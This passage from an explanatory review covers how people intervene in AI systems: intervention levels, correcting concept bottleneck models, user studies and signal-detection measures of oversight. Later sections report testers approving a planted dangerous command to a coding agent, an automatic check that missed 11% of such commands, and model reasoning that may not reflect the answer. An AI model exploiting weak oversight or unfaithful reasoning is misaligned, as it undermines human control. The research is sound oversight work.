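To intervene, a user needs a way to change a single case and enough information to choose the change. A correct change must also improve the model's answer. Developers can't assume it will, because correcting a model's mistakes sometimes makes its answer worse.

### How does an intervention differ from a stop button?

Herrmann places intervention between letting a system run and shutting it down. In one of his examples, a truck's brake assistant may brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off at these junctions and forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend it for a preset time, then signal when it resumed. An emergency stop can also mean a slow and costly restart, so people tend to avoid it and let a doubtful process continue.

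An intervention doesn't reconfigure the system, but frequent interventions can show that it needs reconfiguring. For example, if drivers press the button at every junction, someone should reconfigure the assistant.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. The table applies these levels to systems that decide separate cases, with examples adapted from his.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
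|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects an output and lets the system decide again later | A manager holds back an order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Rejects or changes the output for this case | The manager changes the quantity on an order |
| 3 | Changes the data, threshold or rule behind this output | A plant operator who gets a warning about a pump raises the pressure fluctuation that counts as a fault |
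| 4 | Tries out a change to see what it does | The operator checks whether earlier, correct warnings would still have appeared with the higher threshold |
| 5 | Changes how the system handles some future cases for a time | The manager delays certain types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several linked cases, allowing for side effects | The manager holds an order until a court has ruled, although other deliveries depend on it |

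Levels 5 and 6 are close to reconfiguration; the main difference is that the change expires. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, without observing users, so the order is a hypothesis. For example, rejecting a warning is level 1, but an operator who will be blamed if the pump fails may find it harder than adjusting a threshold.

### What must the interface provide?

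Herrmann's requirements for an interface are:

- information that helps the user decide whether to intervene and what the change will do
- a clear sign of when the intervention starts and ends and who is in control, visible to everyone it affects
- controls that are as easy to reach as an emergency stop
- a quick way to end the intervention and undo its effects
- a record of each intervention, ideally with the user's reasons
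- a choice among the levels that suit the task
- access to the stage where the fault lies, since a system can sense, interpret or act wrongly

These requirements come mostly from general design principles. Herrmann knows of no empirical study that derived them and no system with a complete interface of this kind, so they remain untested as a set. Testing them in a laboratory would be difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that nobody can plan. He also points out that many employees will reject an AI's output only if their organisation backs them.

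Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires some of the same things of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, and can disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require that a user can correct the data behind an output and get a new output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

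### How does a concept bottleneck model work?

A user can overrule any model's output, but can correct what the output is computed from only if the model has parts that the user can read and change. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design with such parts, which is also the design behind the six boxes in the email study. The first stage gives each concept, or named feature, a value, and the second computes the answer from those values alone. To train both stages, developers need examples labelled with the concepts as well as the right answer.

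Suppose a model distinguishes starlings from blackbirds by three concepts, each with a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). With made-up weights, the second stage computes

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{speckled} + 2 \times \text{short tail} - 4 \times \text{yellow eye-ring} - 1$$

A positive score means "starling" and a negative one means "blackbird". A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, turns the score into the probability of a starling.

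The photo shows a blackbird under a tree, with spots of sunlight on its back. Because of these spots, the first stage wrongly gives "speckled" a value of 0.9. It gives "short tail" 0.2 and "yellow eye-ring" 0.3. The score is 2.7 + 0.4 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.9, so the model predicts "starling" with a probability of 71%. A user who sees that the spots are sunlight sets "speckled" to 0. The second stage runs again with the other two values unchanged. The score becomes 0 + 0.4 − 1.2 − 1 = −1.8, and the model now predicts "blackbird" with a probability of 86%.

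This is a level 3 intervention in Herrmann's scheme. The same controls allow level 4, because the user can ask what the model would have answered if the bird had had a short tail. The answers show how the model responds to a concept, but not whether the concept matters in nature.

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on photos of 200 bird species and found that the best way to train them depends on whether users will correct them. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. A concept bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% when both stages learned together, and 24.0% when the second stage learned separately from the true concept values. But the separately trained model gained more from corrections, probably because corrections supply the same kind of values its second stage had learned from.

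### How do researchers measure intervenability?

The full version of Laguna and colleagues' formula for intervenability, the average fall in error after an edit, also averages over the edits that a user might make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim\pi}\big[L(g(\hat{c}),y)-L(g(c'),y)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ its true concept values and $y$ the right answer. The first stage predicts the values $\hat{c}$, which the user changes to $c'$. The second stage is $g$, $L$ measures the error, and $\pi$ describes which edits users make and how often.

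For the blackbird photo, a simple measure of error is the probability that the model gives to the wrong species, the starling.

| Edit | Score | Error | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.71 | |
| "Speckled" to 0 (correct) | −1.8 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| "Yellow eye-ring" to 1 (correct) | −1.9 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| "Short tail" to 0 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| "Yellow eye-ring" to 0 (mistaken) | 2.1 | 0.89 | −0.18 |

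If a script picks one of the three concepts at random and enters its true value, the average fall is (0.57 + 0.58 + 0.09)/3 = 0.41. If a person also picks at random but can't see the thin eye-ring in the photo and sets that concept to 0, the average fall is (0.57 − 0.18 + 0.09)/3 = 0.16. The model is the same in both cases, so an intervenability figure means little without a description of who or what made the edits.

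### Can users edit an ordinary network?

Most networks have no layer of named concepts. Laguna and colleagues make them editable in three steps:

1. They train a small program, called a probe, to read the concepts from the numbers that the network computes midway between input and answer. This takes only a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. The user enters concept values. A search then looks for new midway numbers that the probe reads as those values and that stay close to the original ones.
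3. The rest of the network computes a new answer from the new numbers.

The search in the second step minimises

$$\lambda\, L_c\big(q(z'),c'\big)+d(z,z')$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the original and new numbers, $q$ is the probe and $c'$ contains the user's values. The first term penalises a mismatch with what the user entered, and the second penalises distance from the original numbers. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

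A probe may find a concept that the network hardly uses, and editing it then does little. This may have happened when Laguna and colleagues tested a network on chest X-rays. The network predicted whether a radiologist's report contained any finding, and the concepts were specific findings, such as a fracture. Entering the true findings didn't improve the ordinary network's predictions, although it should have helped a great deal. The researchers then trained the network further to predict correctly after edits. Edits became effective, and the network outperformed a concept bottleneck model. With this extra training, the method is promising for existing systems, but a script made all the edits rather than users.

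### Why do tests with true values overstate what people achieve?

Most other research on these models also uses scripts to intervene, and experiments with people are much rarer. Scripts never introduce the errors that people make when they misread a case. Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true values from what they call an oracle, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses this method.

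The bird photos make the script's task even easier. Their concept labels are unreliable, so researchers usually give all photos of a species the same values by majority vote, which means that a full set of true values nearly identifies the species. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that entering all the values reduced the error to zero on birds but left about 29% of the answers wrong on images of skin diseases. Koh and colleagues call their own bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

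The majority vote can even penalise a careful user. Most of the black terns in the photos have black underparts, but a few have white ones. The vote labels the underparts black for all of them, so a user who correctly enters "white" may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

When a feature is hidden, users should also be able to answer "can't tell" instead of "yes" or "no", and the interface should then leave the model's value unchanged. Shin and colleagues used photos for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so editing should have made no difference. But their script followed the common practice of entering "no" for any feature that wasn't visible, such as the colour of a hidden wing, and the error rose to more than seven times its original level as the number of edits grew.

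Koh and colleagues' test on knee X-rays was more realistic, because most of the concept values came from a single radiologist's reading. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in grading arthritis from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that a radiologist and a model could do better together than either alone, but Koh and colleagues say careful studies with people are needed to prove it. The radiologists had labelled the X-rays for a dataset and weren't responding to a model's mistakes.

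A test described as "human intervention" may involve no human. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with written captions. One program describes the photo and another names the object from the description alone, so a user could correct the text in their own words. In the test, however, a script added a typical phrase for the right class to each caption. Accuracy on the classes the model most often got wrong rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. The script needed the right answer to choose the phrase, and a user who knew the answer wouldn't need the model. The script also didn't check that the phrase fitted the photo.

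### Which concept should the user check first?

Checking every concept takes time, so an interface should direct users to the ones where a correction is most likely to help. Shin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing these concepts. On the bird photos, a script had to enter 43 true values to halve the error when it checked concepts at random, but only 12 when it started with the concepts with the most uncertain predictions.

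Checking the least certain concepts first had a smaller advantage over random order when the script handled related concepts together, as a person does when answering "What colour is the wing?" instead of confirming or rejecting each colour. Halving the error then required checking 11 of the 28 groups in random order, or 7 when the least certain groups came first. Sharing a fixed number of checks across many photos, so that difficult photos received more, also helped.

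In the blackbird example, the least certain concept is the eye-ring, because its value of 0.3 is closest to 0.5. Correcting it changes the answer to "blackbird". But the largest mistake is "speckled", which has a value of 0.9, and a user following this rule would check it last. The method therefore depends on the wrong values being among the least certain ones. The user must also be able to supply the right value, and a person looking at the same photo may find the eye-ring hard to see. The scripts always had the right value, so Shin and colleagues' results don't show how much of the saving would remain if people made the corrections.

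Another method estimates how much the answer would change if the user supplied each concept's value, and starts with the concept that would change it most. This method worked best on the skin images. It runs the second stage about twice for every concept, but this computation normally costs far less than an expert's time.

### When does a correct edit make the answer worse?

A correct edit can do harm when two mistakes cancel each other out. Suppose an email filter correctly labels an email as fraudulent, but has wrongly detected time pressure and missed a suspicious attachment. If the user corrects only the time pressure, the label may change to "legitimate".

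Another cause is leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes this as predicted concept values containing more information than the probability that the concept is present. Suppose habitat helps to distinguish two species but isn't on the list of concepts. If both stages are trained together, the first might learn to give speckled birds a value of 0.95 on lawns and 0.85 in reeds. A user would read both values as "speckled", while the second stage uses the difference to infer the habitat. If the user then sets the value to 1, the second stage loses this information or treats the 1 as strong evidence of a lawn.

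Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that standard training does nothing to prevent concept values from carrying information beyond the concepts themselves. In one test, models had to name an object's shape from concepts that revealed little about it. A standard concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, while two versions that passed on only yes-or-no concept values were right about 24% of the time. The standard model must have got most of its answers from the extra information in its concept values. In other tests, correcting several concepts sometimes increased such models' errors.

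Almudévar and colleagues reduced leakage by penalising the first stage when a concept's value contained information about anything else. Edits then generally worked better, but the models could no longer use the hidden information. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on the shapes fell to 25%. On birds, where the concepts were more informative, it fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that preventing leakage loses too much accuracy, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the bird photos, a model designed to prevent leakage was right 48% of the time. A second model, which also had 500 unnamed values that could carry other information to the second stage, was right 73% of the time. Its training penalised errors that remained after a script had corrected every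 concept, and its accuracy still rose with corrections. However, the user can't read or correct the unnamed values, whereas a model that prevents leakage bases its answer entirely on concepts the user can see.

A model that performs well once all its concepts are corrected may not perform well after only a few corrections, which is all that most users will have time for. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models on bird photos with 50 concepts each and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga proposes, correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the error rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a second penalty for any single correction that increased the error lowered the share of orders in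 which this happened to 51.4% and hardly affected the models' accuracy without corrections.

The increases were very small on average, but the effect on a single photo can be much larger. Harm was also more common when the list of concepts left out more of what mattered for the answer. Developers should therefore test the system after one or two corrections as well as after all of them. Herrmann's undo button offers some protection, but only if the user can tell that the new answer is worse.

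## Do people intervene well, and does it help them?

People change a model's wrong outputs more often than its right ones, but they leave many of the wrong ones unchanged. Experiments have not clearly shown that people decide better when they can edit what a model detected than when they can only look at it.

### What happened when people could edit the concepts?

The best evidence comes from Bogani and colleagues' two studies of concept bottleneck models. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart in photos, with the help of concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had labelled correctly, and nobody learned the right answers.

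| Help | Right answers, emails | Right answers, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, people with any of the three kinds of help did better than people without help, and no kind was significantly better than another. In the bird study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. They did not do significantly better than the group that saw only a label, so the study doesn't show that concepts help more than a label alone. Editing added no measurable benefit over seeing the concepts in either study.

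Seeing the concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes on emails. When the model's label was wrong, people who saw uneditable concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. With birds, the gain came from photos that the model had labelled correctly. When the model was wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time, compared with roughly 69% for people without help, a figure inferred from their other scores. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that editing protected people from the model's errors.

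The bird study also lost 38% of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 had no help, 38 saw only the label and 9 could edit. If attentive people are better at identifying sparrows, those left in the no-help and label-only groups were unusually good at it, and the true benefit of concepts may be larger than the table shows.

### Why does the advantage of editing depend on leaving people out?

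About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). In the bird study, accuracy did not differ significantly between people given editable concepts and people given only the label (p = 0.637). Excluding the 30 who never edited raises the editing group's accuracy from 83% to 86% and makes the difference just significant (p = 0.049).

This exclusion removes people from only one of the two groups. For the average to rise that much, the 30 excluded people must have scored about 77%. Some of them were probably less careful or less interested than the rest. The label-only group must contain such people too, but nobody can identify them because they had nothing to click. If they made up the same share of that group and scored lower by the same margin, the more engaged people in it scored about 82%, compared with 79% for the whole group.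 The advantage of editing is then four points, the same as before the exclusion.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. Their detailed results weaken this argument, because the editing group improved on both tasks after the exclusion. With birds, its odds of a right answer rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of people without help. With emails, they rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times, a smaller increase. Even after the exclusion, people who edited the concepts for birds did not do significantly better than people who could only look at them.

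People were right on 88% of the bird photos where they changed a concept and 79% of those where they didn't. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The bird comparison has a similar weakness to the previous one, because people chose which photos to edit and may have chosen the ones where they could see the bird's features best.

Editing may have looked more promising with birds because the bird concepts were easier to judge. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is more a matter of opinion than whether a bird has a striped chest. When two of the researchers independently checked which concepts were present, they agreed on 90% of the judgements for birds but only 74% for emails.

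Being able to edit concepts may also keep people from rejecting a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the birds the model labelled correctly, people who could only look at the concepts tended to reject the label more often when more concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them showed no such tendency. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was clearly different from zero, so a study designed to test this possibility is needed.

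### What did smaller studies find?

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, one with 12 doctors and trainees in dermatology and one with 104 laypeople. The doctors examined ten images of skin conditions and could change the model's concepts with sliders. The seven who did were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not.

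The laypeople played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some had an accurate model, and others had one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Of the 52 who could edit, 23 did. Among players who saw concepts and sliders but no heatmaps, those who edited the worse model chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for non-editors. With the accurate model, editors did slightly worse than non-editors (83.8% against 86.6%). Each of these two groups had only 13 people, editors and non-editors combined, and the researchers found no significant benefit overall. Self-selection is a problem here too, because players chose whether to edit.

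The edits often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's answer. They tended to lower the accuracy of the dermatology model and the good Blackjack model, and to raise the worse Blackjack model's accuracy or leave it unchanged. We would expect this if people make some mistakes of their own, because a worse model leaves them more errors to fix and less to spoil. The result also supports the earlier doubts about tests in which a script fills in true values.

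With many of their edits, players seemed to be finding out how the model would respond rather than correcting it. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the player moved a slider once, almost to one end. By that rule, 160 of the 243 changes in Blackjack were explorations. Only 29 changed the suggested move.

### How can researchers measure the quality of interventions?

A count of interventions doesn't distinguish a careful user from a meddlesome one. Researchers need at least four figures:

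| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of the model's wrong outputs that the user acts on |
| False-alarm rate | Share of its right outputs that the user acts on |
| Net effect | Wrong outputs put right, minus right outputs spoiled |
| Cost | Time spent watching, deciding and making the change |

It is necessary to measure the net effect because users who notice a mistake don't always correct it. If a filter sorts emails into five types, a user may replace one wrong type with another. This can't happen with only two types, since changing a wrong label always gives the right one.

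The first two measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs. It separates *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs, from *response bias*, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. With a hit rate of $H$ and a false-alarm rate of $F$, the usual formulas are

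$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\big]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero for someone who can't tell errors from correct outputs. A positive $c$ means the person is reluctant to act, and a negative $c$ means they act readily.

Suppose a filter labels 80 of 100 emails correctly, and two users check all of its labels.

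| | Reluctant user | Eager user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels changed, out of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Right labels changed, out of 80 | 8 | 25 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Response bias, $c$ | 0.51 | −0.27 |
| Right labels afterwards | 84 | 72 |

Both users are equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. The eager user catches more mistakes but leaves the filter's results worse than before, because right labels are four times as common as wrong ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate makes many right labels wrong. A manager who looked only at caught mistakes would still prefer the eager user. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of how well people check AI work. It argues that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so a test should also include true but surprising statements that they ought to leave alone.

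The eager user does less harm in total than the less eager one if missing a mistake is more than 3.4 times as harmful as changing a correct label to a wrong one. The best response bias therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common mistakes are. It should also change from case to case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person with a warning system should use one threshold when the system raises an alarm and another when it stays silent.

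The formulas also help interpret Bogani and colleagues' results. In the bird study, people changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%. Sensitivity is therefore about 1.2 for birds and 0.6 for emails, but response bias is almost the same (1.04 and 1.06). People seem to have been equally reluctant to change concepts in both studies, but better at recognising which ones were wrong for birds. If so, a designer could help email readers more by defining the concepts clearly than by urging them to make changes.

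These figures are rough because they pool all participants, although a third never clicked, and count exploratory clicks as corrections. Language models also produced the "true" concept values for the emails, so some apparent false alarms may have been justified. Unfair outputs are even harder to score because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone must choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and false alarms.

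### Does control make people accept a model?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) argued that people will use an imperfect model more willingly if they can change its answers. Earlier work had found that people often abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own.

In their first study, 288 people estimated how 20 American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, based on nine facts about each pupil. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that a statistical model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. One group had to choose between the model's estimates, unchanged, and their own. A second could adjust each of the model's estimates by up to 10 points, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth saw the model's estimates and could use them as they liked. People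 chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its estimates, and their estimates were more accurate as a result.

In the second study, the size of the adjustment people were allowed to make had little effect on their choices, which suggests that they wanted some control but not necessarily a lot. In the third, people who could make only limited changes were about as satisfied as those who could change anything, and after receiving feedback they performed better.

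Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments made forecasts worse, but they argue that letting people adjust a good model can still help overall because more people then use it. Suppose people get 75 of 100 emails right alone, a filter gets 80 right, and 40% of people use it. The average is 77. If letting people edit the filter's output raises use to 80% but lowers its score to 79, the average rises to about 78. But if the filter alone gets only 70 right, the same changes lower the average from 73 to about 70. So wider use helps only when the model, after people's edits, is better than what they would otherwise have done. A company could also get more people to use a bad model by adding a slider that changes almost nothing.

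Later studies give the claim only partial support. Blackjack players who edited concepts agreed with the model more often than those who didn't, but Furby and colleagues warn that some of this was over-reliance. In Bogani and colleagues' studies, editable concepts did not significantly change trust. In both studies, people who actually edited scored lower on one item than with the label alone, as they were less inclined to say that the system could outperform a novice. Perhaps they had seen more of its mistakes. These experiments also did not test whether people would choose to adopt the model's help, since the researchers decided who received it.

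### When do human overseers correct a system, and when do they add errors?

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a decision doesn't by itself improve outcomes and is unlikely to prevent harmful ones, even though lawmakers often require human oversight because they assume a person will catch a system's mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy with it. An overseer can succeed at the first and fail at the others. For example, a driver may take over safely when a car stops working but fail to notice when it follows the wrong lane with high confidence.

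*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for an effective overseer. The person must be able to change what happens, know enough to choose the right action, have enough self-control to carry it out, and want to reduce the risk. A working override button satisfies only the first condition. Self-control includes staying attentive, which may be impossible if the work is very dull.

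The evidence that Sterz and colleagues review is mixed. In some studies, operators caught an automated system's errors. In others, they missed errors or overrode accurate outputs because they were too confident in themselves. For example, in one of the medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their first reading of a knee scan. Many organisations introduce a system because they expect it to outperform their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors. Those employees may still do well if they know something the system doesn't, but not if they simply repeat its task with less skill.

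Overseers can also fail in the opposite way, by hardly ever objecting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by editing files and running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

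Repetition probably wore down people's attention, although testers who had already handled 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click from the start. All the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic check as a replacement for these requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, more than the testers did, but the company doesn't report how many harmless commands either of them blocked in this test. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much better the check was at separating dangerous commands from safe ones. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, is convinced that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11%.

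### How often do people correct AI agents?

People rarely refuse an agent's individual actions, but they often object to its plans and results. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are for routine commands, so a high approval rate is partly reasonable. A plan also gives users more to judge, because they can compare it with what they wanted before the agent starts work.

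*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public record of how people intervene, with almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure afterwards. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, so developers mostly had to notice misunderstandings themselves.

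About 59% of agent-written code ended up in the developers' saved versions. Developers deleted about 30% and rewrote about 3% themselves, and the agents replaced the rest. When working with agents, people seem to intervene mainly by asking for another attempt or discarding the result, and only occasionally by editing it directly.

These figures show how often people intervene but not how well, because nobody marked which objections were justified. They therefore yield neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. Some mistakes clearly got through. Where agents had written almost all the code, an automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per saved line as in code that people had written. Developers in those sessions also kept more of the agent's code, perhaps because it suited the task better or because they checked it less. A language model classified the developers'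 reactions. The sample consists of open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions, so other users may behave differently.

Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. The Decoder reported on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. In it, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, but they also interrupted more often (about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users). They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, or they may have given the agent harder tasks that went wrong more often.

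In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They intervened mainly when the agent departed from their request, and they wanted it to pause where they had seen agents go wrong. Of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype agent that tries to learn such preferences from the user's corrections to its plans and commands. Its developers have not yet tested whether this reduces interruptions without letting more mistakes through.

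An agent that follows its plan will act on a user's edits to that plan, but correcting a faulty step in the reasoning that a language model writes before an answer could leave the answer unchanged. The written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, just as editing a concept does little if the network hardly uses it. Developers therefore need to test whether edits to the reasoning change the output before offering them as a form of control.

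The time a user spends intervening depends on how many problems reach them. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that translated six programs from one programming language to another. The agents raised 125 problems, and another part of the system resolved 96 of them. The user dealt with the remaining 29 by writing instructions, without editing any code. Each took about five minutes, for a total of less than two and a half hours, not counting any time spent watching. Ten of the 29 interventions clarified what the task required, which the user could perhaps have done at the start.

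Companies can also try to reduce the need for intervention. *Wink* (2026) reports a live test at a company where an automatic monitor detected when a coding agent had gone off course and gave it new instructions. Engineers then intervened less often per session, and fewer of the agents' tool calls failed, which suggests that there was less to correct, not that the engineers had stopped paying attention.

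## What makes a user study believable?

A user study is believable if its design rules out other reasons for the result, and most studies of explainable AI don't rule out enough of them. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. Most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a baseline for comparison or a placebo explanation, and their participants and tasks had little in common with real use. Any one of these weaknesses can change a study's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 papers and also found weak methods in many user studies. They want a shared standard for reporting such studies.

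### What should researchers measure?

In spring 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to design experiments that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports the results. One speaker had counted nearly 250 properties that researchers use to judge explainable AI, often with several names for the same thing. Another noted that few experiments in the field have been repeated.

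The seminar recommended both asking people how well they understand a model and testing their understanding, because comparing the two shows who is overconfident. It also distinguished trust from reliance, and warned that a widely used trust questionnaire also measures things other than trust.

The right measures also depend on the purpose. An auditor needs to understand the system and needs explanations that are faithful to it, so team performance is not relevant. When developers use explanations to improve a model, the relevant measure is whether the model improves more than it would have without the explanations, since the developers might have found the same faults anyway.

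### Compared with what?

The measured benefit of an explanation can be large or absent, depending on the comparison. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photos of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with a simulated AI's answer and 74% with its answer and an explanation. The answer and explanation together added 28 percentage points over no help, but the explanation added only six over the answer alone. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better than if they had copied every answer.

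Even a label-only control can't show whether an explanation's content helped, because people may pay more attention when there is more on the screen. A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing new, can separate the effect of the content from the effect of extra attention. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, highlighting random words gave people most of the benefit of highlighting important ones.

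Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested placebo explanations with 189 people who chose the best age for claiming an American state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each. One group got nothing more. A second also got a placebo explanation, such as that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most. A third instead got a usable reason, such as that people with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. All the groups then did ten new cases without help.

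Participants' choices were off by 2.87 years on average with no explanation, 3.05 with placebos and 2.52 with usable reasons. Usable reasons were significantly better than placebos, but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.07). When the researchers scored the same choices by the bonus they earned, usable reasons were significantly better than both. The conclusion depended on the control group and the scoring.

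People were as satisfied with the AI that gave placebos as with the one that gave usable reasons, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers argue that a group without explanations is too weak a control, because almost any explanation will please people more than none. In the pension study, however, people given placebos were not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people given no explanation.

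An existing method can also be a useful control. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a tool that highlights similar passages in a research paper and a potential reviewer's profile. The tool helped people more than no explanation and more than an existing explanation method. The second comparison makes the result relevant to developers who already have a method.

### Can a simplified task stand in for the real one?

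Buçinca and colleagues also gave 183 other people a simplified version of the meal task, in which they saw the true fat content and only had to predict the AI's answer. In both versions, people saw two kinds of explanation, one showing four similar meals and one listing the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
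| More trusted explanation | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy with similar meals | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
| Accuracy with ingredients | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Results from the simplified task also didn't show that seeing similar meals would help people notice the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can skip it when making their own decision.

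Even asking people to talk while they work may change the result. In a third study, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred similar meals, as in the simplified task. The group was tiny, but speaking may have made them examine explanations they would otherwise have ignored.

Forward simulation is still a reasonable test for an auditor, whose job is to understand the model, but it is a poor substitute for watching a dietitian make decisions.

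### How often should the model be wrong?

How often the model is wrong in a study can determine which explanation scores best. The meal results give separate accuracies for right and wrong advice, so we can calculate overall accuracy at other error rates, assuming people would still treat each answer the same way.

| Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | People's accuracy with similar meals | People's accuracy with ingredients |
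|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.5% | 77.7% |
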